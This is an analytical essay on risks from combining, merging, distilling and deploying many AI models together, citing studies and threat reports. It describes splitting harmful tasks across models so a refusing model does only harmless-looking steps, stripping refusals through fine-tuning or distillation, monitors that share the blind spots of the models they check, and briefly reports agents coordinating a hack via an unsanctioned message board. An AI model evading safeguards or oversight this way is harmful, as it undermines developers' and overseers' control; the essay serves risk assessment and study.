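Combining models also raised success rates on other tasks. On 130 requests for harmful scripts, the best pair succeeded 21.5 percent of the time, compared with 10.8 percent for the best single model. In three sets of 100 requests for explicit images, OpenAI's closed DALL-E 3 and the open Stable Diffusion together succeeded 14, 30 and 54 percent of the time, compared with 4, 2 and 12 percent for the best single model in each set.

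### How much weight the experiment can bear

Claude 3 Opus wrote the coding questions and GPT-4 judged the answers. Jones and colleagues say that paying experts to write the questions and label all 12,000 outputs would have cost too much, and admit that some of their own team struggled to judge the code without a model's help. However, the judge would have had to favour code from combinations very heavily to turn a true rate of 3 percent into 43, and the adversary did not try to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The image results avoid this problem because the researchers labelled the images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which models had made them. In a small test of manipulative social media posts, GPT-4 also stood in for the readers, so that test is weak evidence about real people.

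All the models date from 2024 or earlier and are far behind current ones. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues later found in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (2025) that combinations also raised misuse success rates with newer models, including GPT-5.

The weakest part of the experiment is probably the single-model side of the comparison. Jones and colleagues did not try exhaustively to jailbreak the closed models (get round their refusals), and they suspect that stronger jailbreaks would have beaten the combinations on some tasks. If so, the true chained risk was smaller than the measured gain. They reply that human attackers also have limited skill, and that a combination would still work against a model nobody could jailbreak. That seems a good defence of the claim that chains matter, but a weaker defence of any particular estimate of how much risk they add.

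The result is awkward for developers because the closed model can contribute to harm just by doing harmless work competently. It would correctly pass any test for harmful outputs. Its developer cannot easily fix the problem by making it refuse more requests, because it would have to refuse work that ordinary customers need. Jones and colleagues point out that even a model that can only explain information well could help an attacker, and that the same skill could help defenders find bugs. They conclude that developers should weigh both effects when deciding whether to release a model, and should repeat their assessments as other companies' models appear.

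Kapoor and colleagues' complaint about information that is available anyway partly applies here too, because the experiments compare a pair of models with single models, but never with one model plus published sources. But the closed model produced work tailored to the specific task, which a textbook does not do.

### When every model in the pool is open

In the pairs that account for these results, the more skilled model was a closed one that refused harmful requests. An actor who uses only open models can instead fine-tune them to remove refusals.

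Suppose a task has three steps, and a strong model could do each with probability 0.9 but always refuses the second. A weak, compliant model succeeds at the steps with probabilities 0.3, 0.8 and 0.3. Alone, the strong model never completes the task, and the weak model completes it with probability 0.072. If the weak model does the second step and the strong model does the other two, the probability rises to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.648, most of which is chained risk. If the strong model is open-weight and someone removes the refusal without damaging its skills, it completes the task alone with probability 0.729, and using the weak model for any step doesn't raise that.

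The total risk has gone up, even though the chained risk has vanished. Testers can now find the risk by evaluating a single model, if they first remove its safeguards, as Tse and colleagues recommend for open-weight developers. Jones and colleagues' results tend to support this. The two open models that did best alone gained less from a closed partner than Llama 2 70B did, and the better of the two gained almost nothing.

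Chaining models makes sense only when no single model is the best choice at every step. Once models no longer differ in what they refuse to do, they may still differ in skill, cost and modality (the kind of data a model handles, such as text, images or protein structures).

There is little evidence on whether open models gain skill when combined. In the coding tests, Jones and colleagues paired every open model with closed ones and never with another open one. Their closest test of an open pair was apparently a control in the image experiment that combined Stable Diffusion with a derivative of it. This raised the success rate from 0 to 12 percent on one set of requests and from 1 to 4 percent on another, but did not raise it on the third. Jones and colleagues expect combinations to help where models have different tools, information or specialisms, but they did not test this.

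A chain may also add little on easy tasks. According to Brown and colleagues, web searches and open models without safety training are enough to solve most tasks in existing safety tests. To measure what a stronger model added, they had to select harder questions that weaker open models got wrong. As open models improve, a single model will probably be able to do tasks that once required several, and the tasks that only a combination of models can do will be harder ones.

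Filtering a model's training data could leave a skill gap that remains after its refusals are removed. A model trained on filtered data, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and an older or smaller one trained without the filter could complement each other as a refusing model and a compliant one do. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the filter's protection such a pairing would undo. It might undo little if restoring the missing skill takes more than information.

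The best evidence is for combining models of different modalities, though it comes from benign work. No model in the protein chain refuses requests, and AlphaFold2 and RFdiffusion are both publicly available. The models succeed together because each handles a different part of the problem. However, they are specialists whose inputs and outputs fit each other, and two general-purpose chatbots have much less reason to divide a task.

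Splitting work among models can save money even when one model is the best at everything. Suppose a large model costs ten times as much per step as a small one, and only one step in three needs the large one. A three-step attempt then costs 12 units with a chain and 30 with the large model alone, so the same budget buys two and a half times as many attempts. This is a plausible reason to combine open models, since Moonshot's Kimi K3 needs dozens of accelerators and many others fit on a laptop. Some people rent the largest models from a host that filters requests, which partly restores the division between willing and unwilling models.

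Few actors are limited to open models, so someone assessing a new open release has to consider how it could be combined with the closed models already on the market. In the coding test, moving from Llama 2 13B to Llama 2 70B raised the open model's success rate on its own from 0 to 3.3 percent. When the open model was paired with Claude 3 Opus, the same change raised the combined success rate from 4 to 42.7 percent. A marginal-risk assessment that tested the larger Llama by itself would have missed most of what it added on this task.

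### Malicious actors who used several models

OpenAI's threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) describes real cases and names the use of several models as a growing pattern. An influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. A group of Chinese-language accounts asked ChatGPT for help with phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or access). According to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025), the group was researching automation that it wanted to run on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. OpenAI also confirmed that one actor it had banned was the one Anthropic had recently reported, which suggests that the actor was using both companies' models.

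OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a larger case. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The reports described a much wider effort, with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts, that used AI models, especially Chinese ones, running on the operators' own machines.

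These cases show that some actors have access to several models and switch between them. It is much less clear whether any of the cases amounts to chained risk. The Russian operation comes closest, since one model's output was apparently meant to be another's input, and the two models handled different modalities. But a person can also write prompts for a video model, and there is no measure of how much worse the videos would have been with human-written prompts. The campaign against the prime minister looks more like substitution. One model refused to help with the planning, and the operators evidently managed with other models, their own staff, or both.

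Other operations did much of their work with one company's models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes a suspected Russian espionage group that used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data. The report mentions only Anthropic's models in that case. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation that used ChatGPT to write posts, produce code for managing accounts, process text and polish internal work reports. If one general-purpose model is good enough at every step, as may have been true in these cases, chaining several models adds little.

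The companies see only part of the misuse. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models. More sophisticated actors may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched. Anthropic adds that it chose its cases because they were notable and new, so they cannot show how common any pattern is.

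There is probably a further bias against finding chains, because companies tend to discover actors through suspicious-looking requests. In the chains that Jones and colleagues built, the closed model received only harmless-looking work. Its developer would have little reason to notice an actor who sent it only such work, so the published cases may be those in which the operators were careless.

Evidence about consequences is even weaker. OpenAI could not verify the scammers' claims about their earnings. It also found that AI-generated content did not by itself seem to determine how well an operation did. Posts from the same batch drew anywhere from almost no views to tens of thousands, and the popularity of the account that posted them probably mattered more than the use of AI. Ben Nimmo, a lead investigator at OpenAI, told Axios that most of the actors were improving tactics they already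 used. To demonstrate chained risk in a real case, an investigator would need records from every model involved and a reasonable estimate of how well the same people would have done using only the best of those models. The developer of a closed model has at most the records from its own model.

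## Models built from other models, and the failures they share

The models in a chain stay separate, so someone with the right records could list them. People also build new models from old ones, commonly through fine-tuning, merging, adapters and distillation, and outsiders often can't tell which models the result came from. One released model can lead to many derived models, and a test of the original covers them only as far as they still behave like it. Models with a shared origin also tend to have the same weaknesses, so products that look independent can fail together.

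### Merging

Merging combines the weights of two or more existing models. In the simplest version, the models have the same architecture, usually because they descend from the same base, and a program averages each weight in one with the corresponding weight in the other:

merged weight = λ × (weight in model A) + (1 − λ) × (weight in model B),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets A's share. If a weight is 0.40 in A and 0.60 in B, and λ is one half, the merged model gets 0.50. Another version starts from the common base, works out how far fine-tuning moved each weight in each model, and adds the movements together. Both are cheap because nobody has to repeat the training. Someone who merges a model that is good at mathematics with one that is good at medicine hopes to get a model that is good at both.

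The averaging ignores what each weight does, so it can mix in bad behaviour as well as skills. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (2024), Hammoud and colleagues found that several popular merging methods passed on unsafe behaviour along with expertise. They proposed treating safety as one more skill, by generating examples of safe answers and using them to decide how to combine the parent models.

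Later work has shown that merging can also help preserve a model's safety training. According to *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025), averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning reduces the loss of safety and improves performance on the new task. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes other methods with the same aim, but warns that people could also use merging to weaken safety training.

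Some of the damage may be hard to detect. In *AlignMerge* (2025), simple merging produced a small number of borderline answers. An automatic toxicity classifier scored them below its cut-off, although other measures showed that the merged model had drifted away from its safe parent. A tester who counted only answers above the cut-off would have recorded no change. The paper proposes a rival merging method, which was a reason to look for faults in the simple one, but any test with a cut-off can miss changes below it.

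*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) argues that merging an open model with the base model it was made from adds no new risk, because the base is already public. The paper tests such merges on two models, one from Google's Gemma family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. As the base's share of the merge rose, safety scores on a toxicity test fell to roughly the base's level. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed, staying between 60 and 62 percent for Qwen.

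That is a marginal-risk argument, and it seems sound if anyone who would misuse the merged model could have used the base equally well. It doesn't extend to merging two fine-tuned models with different skills, because the result might do something that neither parent could. Evaluating the parents would miss this, and testing every merge is impractical. A hundred fine-tuned versions of one base can be paired in 4,950 ways, and each pair can be merged at many values of λ.

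### Adapters and the deepfake study

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves and leaves the original weights alone. The most common kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A layer of a model is largely a table of numbers, W. LoRA keeps W fixed and learns two thin tables, B and A, whose product has the same dimensions as W. The adapted layer then uses

W + B × A.

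If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, together they contain about 131,000, less than 1 percent as many. People can therefore share adapters as small separate files, and anyone who already has the base needs to download only the adapter.

An evaluation of the base model tests only its weights, W. The adapter may not exist until months later, and it can't generate anything without the base model, so testing either one separately reveals little about how the two behave together.

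The best measured case involves deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic images of identifiable people. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected every model variant tagged "Celebrity" by its uploader on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. They found 34,439, which were downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. Four in five were LoRA adapters. They also hand-labelled 15,349 of the more popular variants of two open model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,080 of these were made to depict a specific person, and 96 percent of the people depicted were women. Not all were famous, and one person whose variant was tagged "Celebrity" had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

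The average Celebrity variant had about 430 downloads. Almost any single adapter would look trivial in an assessment of risk to society, though not to the person it depicts. Many of these people are probably too obscure for the base model to depict convincingly without an adapter, so testing the base model alone would not have revealed the problem either. The total comes from a few flexible base models and thousands of small additions by 2,804 uploaders, half of whom contributed only one.

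A better base model can also raise the output of its whole family. Uploads jumped in August 2024, the month Flux came out. The timing is consistent with Flux causing the jump but doesn't prove it. In the hand-labelled set, 29 percent of Flux variants were deepfakes, compared with 7 percent of Stable Diffusion variants.

Hawkins and colleagues measured supply and downloads, not harm, and a download could lead to no images or to thousands. For ethical reasons they generated no images, and they had to infer sexual intent from tags and descriptions. Of the Celebrity variants, 14.5 percent had the tag "sexy" and 0.2 percent had the tag "nude", but Civitai's rules forbade suggestive depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid explicit words. The study also excludes anything people share privately. Image editing software had already made such pictures possible, so part of the harm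 is not new, but given the study's numbers it is hard to argue that open models added little.

### Distillation

In distillation, one model (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). In the classic form, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to all possible answers, which contain more information than the top answer alone. With language models, developers often instead have the teacher write many answers and fine-tune the student on them. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, it also published six smaller models, based on Qwen and Llama, that it had trained on R1's answers.

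The student need not contain any of the teacher's weights, so it can have a different size and architecture, and the teacher can be a closed model. What the student learns depends on which of the teacher's answers its developer includes in the training data. If none of them is a refusal, the student may gain the teacher's skill without its tendency to refuse. The student will also tend to repeat the teacher's systematic mistakes. Testing the teacher does not show whether the student has lost the refusals or inherited the mistakes. The student may also be worse than the teacher at everything, and a test of the teacher would then overstate the risk.

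Distillation also makes ancestry harder to trace. The models distilled from R1 got their starting weights from Qwen or Llama and their training data from R1, so a record of only their starting weights would omit R1.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps the families of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the descriptions their uploaders provide. It links two models wherever an uploader declared one to be a fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantization (a copy compressed by storing each weight less precisely) of the other.

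One family starts with a model from IBM's Granite 3.1 series and has 147 members over five generations. The base model has 18 direct descendants: five fine-tunes and 13 quantizations. Only two of these, both fine-tunes, have descendants of their own, and the other 128 members of the family all come from them. Many family trees are broad and shallow, but some lineages are nearly 40 generations deep. Merges are much rarer than the other kinds of derivative.

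Documentation shrinks as models are derived from other models. A parent's model card, which describes the model's purpose and limitations, is on average about twice as long as its derivative's. Around 30 percent of derivatives have a card containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". Someone who builds a derivative may know little about how its ancestors were tested, and someone who downloads it may know less.

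Legal restrictions also tend to weaken. The licence changed in about 15 percent of some 320,000 parent-child pairs, usually to one with fewer restrictions. Google's Gemma licence, for example, prohibits some uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the terms. Derivatives of Gemma models that switch licence mostly adopt one of two common licences without these conditions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pull towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement.

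Siblings also had more similar descriptions than parents and children did, so fine-tuning seems to change models in consistent directions. However, the descriptions cover tags, languages and licences, not behaviour, so two models with nearly identical descriptions could respond very differently to a dangerous request. The map also omits undeclared relationships and has no category for distillation.

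### How failures coincide

A correlated failure occurs when several models fail on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Suppose models A and B each fail on 5 percent of cases. The probability that both fail on a given case is

P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A fails).

If models A and B each fail on 5 percent of cases and their failures are independent, both fail on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 percent, of cases. If B instead fails on half of the cases where A fails, both fail on 0.05 × 0.5, or 2.5 percent, of cases, ten times as many.

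| Overlap | Both fail | At least one fails | Total failures per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.25% | 9.75% | 100 |
| Half the failures shared | 2.5% | 7.5% | 100 |
| All failures shared | 5% | 5% | 100 |

Correlation between models' failures matters when one model is supposed to catch another's mistakes, because a case that both get wrong goes unnoticed. It also matters when many failures at once do more damage than the same number spread over time, because correlation concentrates failures without changing their total number. If a hundred products each fail on 5 percent of cases independently, about five fail on any given case, and more than 15 almost never do. If they all contain the same model and fail identically, all hundred fail on one case in twenty and none fail on the rest.

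Testing each model alone gives a 5 percent failure rate in every row of the table. To distinguish the rows, testers have to give both models the same cases and compare the results case by case. They also need many cases, since even with a thousand they should expect two or three joint failures if the models fail independently and 25 if half the failures are shared.

### How similar the models' mistakes are

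In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly. They compared every pair of models on each of two public leaderboards. On HELM, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs agreed on an average of 60 percent of their joint errors, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would have given 33 percent. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, agreement averaged 42 percent, against about 13 percent by chance.

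On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement on errors between models, and sharing a base architecture with about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer and architecture. Buying from different companies may therefore give less protection as models improve. Similar training data across companies may explain the pattern, but the study didn't test this.

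The measure shows how similar two models' answers are when both fail, but not how often both fail, so it differs slightly from the one in the worked example. Two models could rarely fail together and still give the same wrong answer whenever they did. An identical wrong answer is the dangerous outcome for a user who compares two models and trusts them when they agree.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) gives more direct evidence of shared failure. Out of more than 12,000 questions, there were 160 that all 37 models tested got wrong. If each model had failed independently on half the questions, the probability of all 37 failing on any given question would have been less than one in 100 billion. Some of the 160 may just be very hard, or have a mistake in the answer key. But difficulty is a common cause of correlated failure, and a backup model doesn't help if it fails on the same hard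 cases as the model it replaces.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that, when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. The majority's answer was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. If 15 models made independent errors and were each right 70 percent of the time, their majority answer would be right 95 percent of the time.

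But on 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. Someone who could recognise a correct answer could therefore have scored about 8 percentage points higher than the best model by trying all 15. The adversaries in Jones and colleagues' experiments had this ability, since they could test whether an output was the one they wanted. Such a person gains less from a larger pool when the models fail at the same points, but these correlated failures do more harm to people who rely on a vote or a second opinion.

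Shared failures also affect testing. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company to grade the others without an answer key. The graders overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company, because they marked wrong answers as correct when they made the same errors. A filter or monitor built from the same base as the model it checks could have the same weakness.

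### The monoculture argument

Concern about everyone relying on the same algorithm predates the current generation of language models. In farming, a monoculture is a large area planted with a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, argued that an algorithmic monoculture can do harm even without a shock comparable to a crop disease.

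Suppose two firms each want to hire one person from the same applicants. Each can use its own imperfect ranking or a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that picks second gets the algorithm's second choice. If it used its own ranking instead, it would often get its first choice, because the other firm would have hired someone else. The first choice from a slightly worse ranking can be better than the second choice from a better one. Each firm may still prefer the algorithm, even though the two would hire better people in total if they didn't share it. A tool that improves decisions when one firm uses it can therefore make them worse overall when every firm does.

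The size of the loss is less clear. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open whether the same is true in other models of monoculture. Kim and colleagues also cite a theoretical argument that applicants can benefit on average, because about as many people get hired and those with several offers have more choice.

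An average can still hide a group that is always rejected. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants for the same job description. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, about 0.3 percent would have got no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm instead picked a language model at random from a common set, about 20 percent got none. If every firm had used the same model and it ranked consistently, 75 percent would have got none. Some applicants were probably unsuitable, and two firms sometimes drew the same model, so the 20 percent is not all error. The simulation gives stronger evidence that different models still agree a lot than that their agreement is unfair.

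### What happens when someone fixes the original

Derivatives can keep a base model's mistakes. On HELM, a Llama model that handles images and a related text-only Llama model gave the same answer on 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong. But further training can remove a flaw by accident, or add a new one.

According to Tse and colleagues, a base model can pass on flaws such as biases, vulnerability to attack and an ability to game monitoring after release to the models built from it. Other flaws can first appear in a derived model. Casper and colleagues point out that open models often pass through many hands, sometimes in different countries, and that any contributor can introduce a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. It may then be hard to establish who is responsible.

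If the original developer finds a flaw and publishes corrected weights, existing derivatives still contain the old ones. Downstream developers must retrain each fine-tune on the new base and redo each merge with corrected parents, and an adapter may work badly with weights it wasn't trained on. Some of these developers will have lost interest or deleted their data. If each derivative is rebuilt with probability 0.7 once its parent is fixed, the correction reaches a derivative four steps from the base with probability 0.7⁴, or about 0.24.

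The 0.7 is invented, and the calculation probably understates how many users a correction reaches. Popular derivatives are likely to get more attention than obscure ones, so the share of users who receive a correction may well exceed the share of models that do. An author can also go back to the corrected base directly, but would lose what the intermediate versions added.

Closed models concentrate use too. If thousands of products send requests to one company's model, they all inherit its flaws, and a bad update reaches them on the same day. Kim and colleagues' results include closed models, so correlated error isn't limited to open ones. Their two leaderboards can't show which kind is worse, because the questions have different numbers of options. Open release gives customers more base models to choose from, and Tse and colleagues argue that it reduces dependence on any single point of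 failure. But the gain is smaller than the number of models suggests, because models can share a base, as all 146 descendants of the Granite model do.

Open release also lets outside researchers look for flaws and attempt repairs, as the work on merging for safety shows. It lets them study shared ancestry too. Kim and colleagues could link errors to base architecture only on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where the models are open and their architecture is known. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, but the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

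This is a good reply to the claim that openness makes flaws harder to find, but it is less convincing on the problem of old derivatives. The provider of a closed model can replace it for everyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. Outsiders may find a flaw in an open model sooner and publish a repair, but a clinic running a four-generation-old derivative with an automatically generated model card may never learn that the repair applies to its model.

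## Effects that appear only when many models act together

An interaction effect is a property of a population of models that testing each model alone does not predict. Suppose groups of 24 agents must each agree on one of two words, and every agent picks each word half the time when tested alone. An assessor would expect the groups to settle on each word about equally often. If they settle on the same word nine times out of ten, the excess over half comes from the interaction between agents.

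An interaction effect can arise without anyone intending it, whereas someone assembles a chain for a purpose. It also differs from correlated failure, which needs no contact between models. If thousands of navigation apps contain the same map error, each would send its drivers down the wrong lane even if it were the only app in use. If the lane jams because every app reacts to traffic that the others have diverted, the jam is an interaction effect. Running the models separately on the same cases would still produce a correlated failure but not an interaction effect.

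### The naming game

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play the naming game, which researchers have long used to study how people come to share conventions. Their study, *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, was published in *Science Advances* in 2025. At each step, a program pairs two agents at random, and each chooses a letter from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt gives an agent its last five encounters and its score but never mentions a wider group, so nothing in the game rewards agreement across the population.

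The standard population had 24 agents and ten letters, and larger tests went up to 200 agents or 26 letters. All agents in a population ran on the same model. Three of the models were open-weight (the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1) and one was closed (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Populations of all four models settled on a single letter, and all but Llama 2 did so within 15 rounds.

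The more important result came from a version with only Q and M. None of the models showed a detectable preference on its first choice, but the populations settled on one letter more often than the other. Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8 percent of the time in their first encounter and 56.3 percent in their third. The shift came from how they responded to failure. An agent that had played M and then Q, and failed to match both times, went back to M 85 percent of the time. An agent that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q only 45 percent of the time. Once M was slightly ahead, agents succeeded with it more often, which made them more likely to choose it again.

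Flint Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the letter the population had rejected. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2 percent in a Llama 3 population (one agent in 48) to 67 percent with Llama 2. These figures don't allow a clean comparison between models, because the Llama 3 populations were twice as large as the others and their agents remembered three encounters instead of five. An earlier experiment with people had found a threshold of 25 percent. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents.

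### A dispute over what the game shows

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised two objections. The first was that the game's code favours a word once two agents have matched on it, which makes later agreement trivial. The second was that the game may have been in the training data, and the models may be reproducing the published outcome. They described the game to 14 models, ten times each, and most identified it as a coordination game and said that repeating a successful choice was the best move. Fewer predicted that the whole group would converge.

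In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli answered that every model they asked described the game as having only two players. If agents had stuck to their first successful choice, different pairs would have settled on different letters, preventing a common convention. A population following a remembered script would also not have switched to a committed minority's convention.

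The objections seem stronger against the claim that conventions arise spontaneously than against the collective bias. A rule that treats all letters alike cannot explain why a population favours M over Q, and an agent cannot learn which letter to favour from the literature on coordination games. For risk assessment, whether a population's behaviour is original or memorised also matters little if tests of single agents fail to reveal it.

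However, "unbiased" here describes only an agent's first choice. The lopsided response to failure is a property of a single model, and testers could have found it by giving one agent invented histories. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) used a similar method in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. They recorded how a model responds to every possible memory, simulated populations from those records, and got results close to those from live agents. So whether something counts as an interaction effect depends on which tests the assessor has run. Tests of one model can reveal a good deal about a group if they cover the situations the group will create, but ordinary single-model evaluations aren't designed to cover them.

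### Larger groups and stronger opinions

The same follow-up replaced letters with socially loaded word pairs, such as "man" and "woman". It covered 11 pairs and four models, including the closed GPT-4o, with 1,000 runs of 24 agents for each combination. Interaction sometimes amplified a model's initial preference, sometimes reversed it, and sometimes created a new one. When the choice was between "her" and "his", populations of Alibaba's Qwen and Microsoft's Phi settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences.

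Group size also affected which word the agents chose. Llama agents choosing between "straight" and "gay" initially preferred "straight", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Beyond a certain size, every group that reached agreement chose the same word. This threshold was two agents for one combination of model and word pair and around 10,000 for another, so results from 24 agents may not hold for a thousand.

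De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied opinions instead of conventions. Each agent saw a list of the other agents' positions on a question with two sides, A and B, and then picked a side. If m is the share supporting A minus the share supporting B, the probability that an agent picks A was close to

P(m) = ½ (1 + tanh[β(m + h)]),

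where tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their own leaning towards A. A group can remain stuck on the side its members lean against if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β).

When β = 2, this limit is about 0.27. With a mild leaning toward A of h = 0.1, an agent picks A 60 percent of the time in an evenly split group, but only 6 percent of the time if 90 percent of the others support B. According to the formula, a group that starts with slightly more than 60 percent for B ends up with about 96 percent for B. With h = 0.3, the group would return to A from any starting point.

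The formula also gives the number of stubborn agents, which never change sides, needed to tip a group. In this example, moving the group from A to B takes about 28 stubborn agents per 100 ordinary ones, and moving it back takes about 11. Once the group has tipped, it keeps its new position even if the stubborn agents leave. De Marzo and colleagues confirmed this pattern with 50 agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B. On a question about gender identity, 35 stubborn agents permanently reversed the group's position. On renewable energy versus fossil fuels, even 225 stubborn agents moved the group only while they were present.

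Gemma groups could get stuck on more than 60 percent of the 100 opinion pairs, compared with about 60 percent for Google's closed Gemini model and 30 percent for OpenAI's. In the study, a "misaligned" group is one stuck on a different side from the one it would reach from an even start, even if the question is cats versus dogs. The agents exchanged no arguments and took no actions, so the result is stronger evidence of conformity than of danger.

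The naming game is even further from harm to society, since it affects no one whether 24 agents say Q or M. For a similar bias to hurt people, agents would have to meet repeatedly, adapt to one another, and settle something that matters, such as which job applicants or suppliers to prefer. People would also have to miss the result or be unable to reverse it. Flint Ashery and colleagues list several conditions their study lacked, including realistic social networks, sensitive norms, and populations that mix different models or include humans. The follow-up added sensitive words, but none of the three studies mixed models within a population, as an ecosystem of open and closed models would.

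### Kinds of multi-agent failure

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) covers a broader range of failures and sorts them by the agents' goals. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two self-driving cars both try to avoid a crash but follow incompatible rules for giving way. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, for instance by exhausting a shared resource. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when pricing programs keep prices high.

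Seven risk factors can lead to these failures:

| Risk factor | How it can cause trouble |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Private information leads to deception or failed bargains |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents or their links spreads through the group |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition favours undesirable behaviour |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents that adapt to one another create feedback loops |
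| Commitment and trust | Agents can't make credible promises, or make credible threats |
| Emergent agency | A group gains abilities or goals that no member has |
| Multi-agent security | Groups open new ways to attack, or to be attacked |

Hammond and colleagues say that the factors may overlap and that the list may be incomplete. They count correlated failure among the network effects, and they cite Jones and colleagues' experiments with combined models as an example of dangerous capabilities that no single model has. Their categories therefore cover more than interaction effects as defined here. The agents in the naming game coordinated successfully, so the game fits better under destabilising dynamics, which include abrupt shifts in a whole group's behaviour, than under any of the three failures.

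When the report appeared in February 2025, groups of advanced agents were still rare, and most of its categories described what might happen. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) have since reported, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an inquiry for the evaluation organisation METR, that many OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, though these were all closed models from one developer.

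### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could lead to human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. On the decisive route, one abrupt event causes the catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. The accumulative route is gradual, with the combined effects of many smaller disruptions weakening society until it collapses after a trigger it could once have survived.

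Her example is set in 2040, after manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance, mass unemployment and the loss of rights have each done damage that seemed bearable. A cyberattack then cuts power on three continents, and markets crash. People no longer trust official information, so they can't organise a response, and regional wars follow.

Marginal risk can build up across releases before any disaster has happened. In the case Kasirzadeh describes, harms have already occurred, and each one makes the next worse. Ten disruptions can then do more than ten times the damage of one, and assessing each harm separately would miss the extra damage.

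Kasirzadeh considers two objections. The first is that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out, so a collapse may not be an existential catastrophe. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. That is good evidence that shocks spread, but economies recovered from the pandemic, so it does little to show that shocks are irreversible. The second objection is that the model is too complex to be useful, because nobody can track so many small effects. She replies that the complexity is real and that acknowledging it helps people decide what to monitor. This is a fair defence of the research programme, but she leaves open where the critical thresholds lie. Until someone estimates them, it is hard to say what observation would count against the hypothesis.

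Another problem is that the trigger in her scenario, a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, might be catastrophic even for a healthy society. The example would better support the claim that risk accumulates gradually if the final shock were of a kind that countries have already survived.

### Whether open weights make it worse

Neither Kasirzadeh's argument nor the experiments depend on whether weights are public. A model plays the naming game the same way whether or not its weights can be downloaded. The effects appear in both open and closed models, so openness isn't necessary for them, but this doesn't show whether openness makes them more common or more harmful. Openness can matter only by changing who runs the agents, how people modify them, and who can notice and stop a problem.

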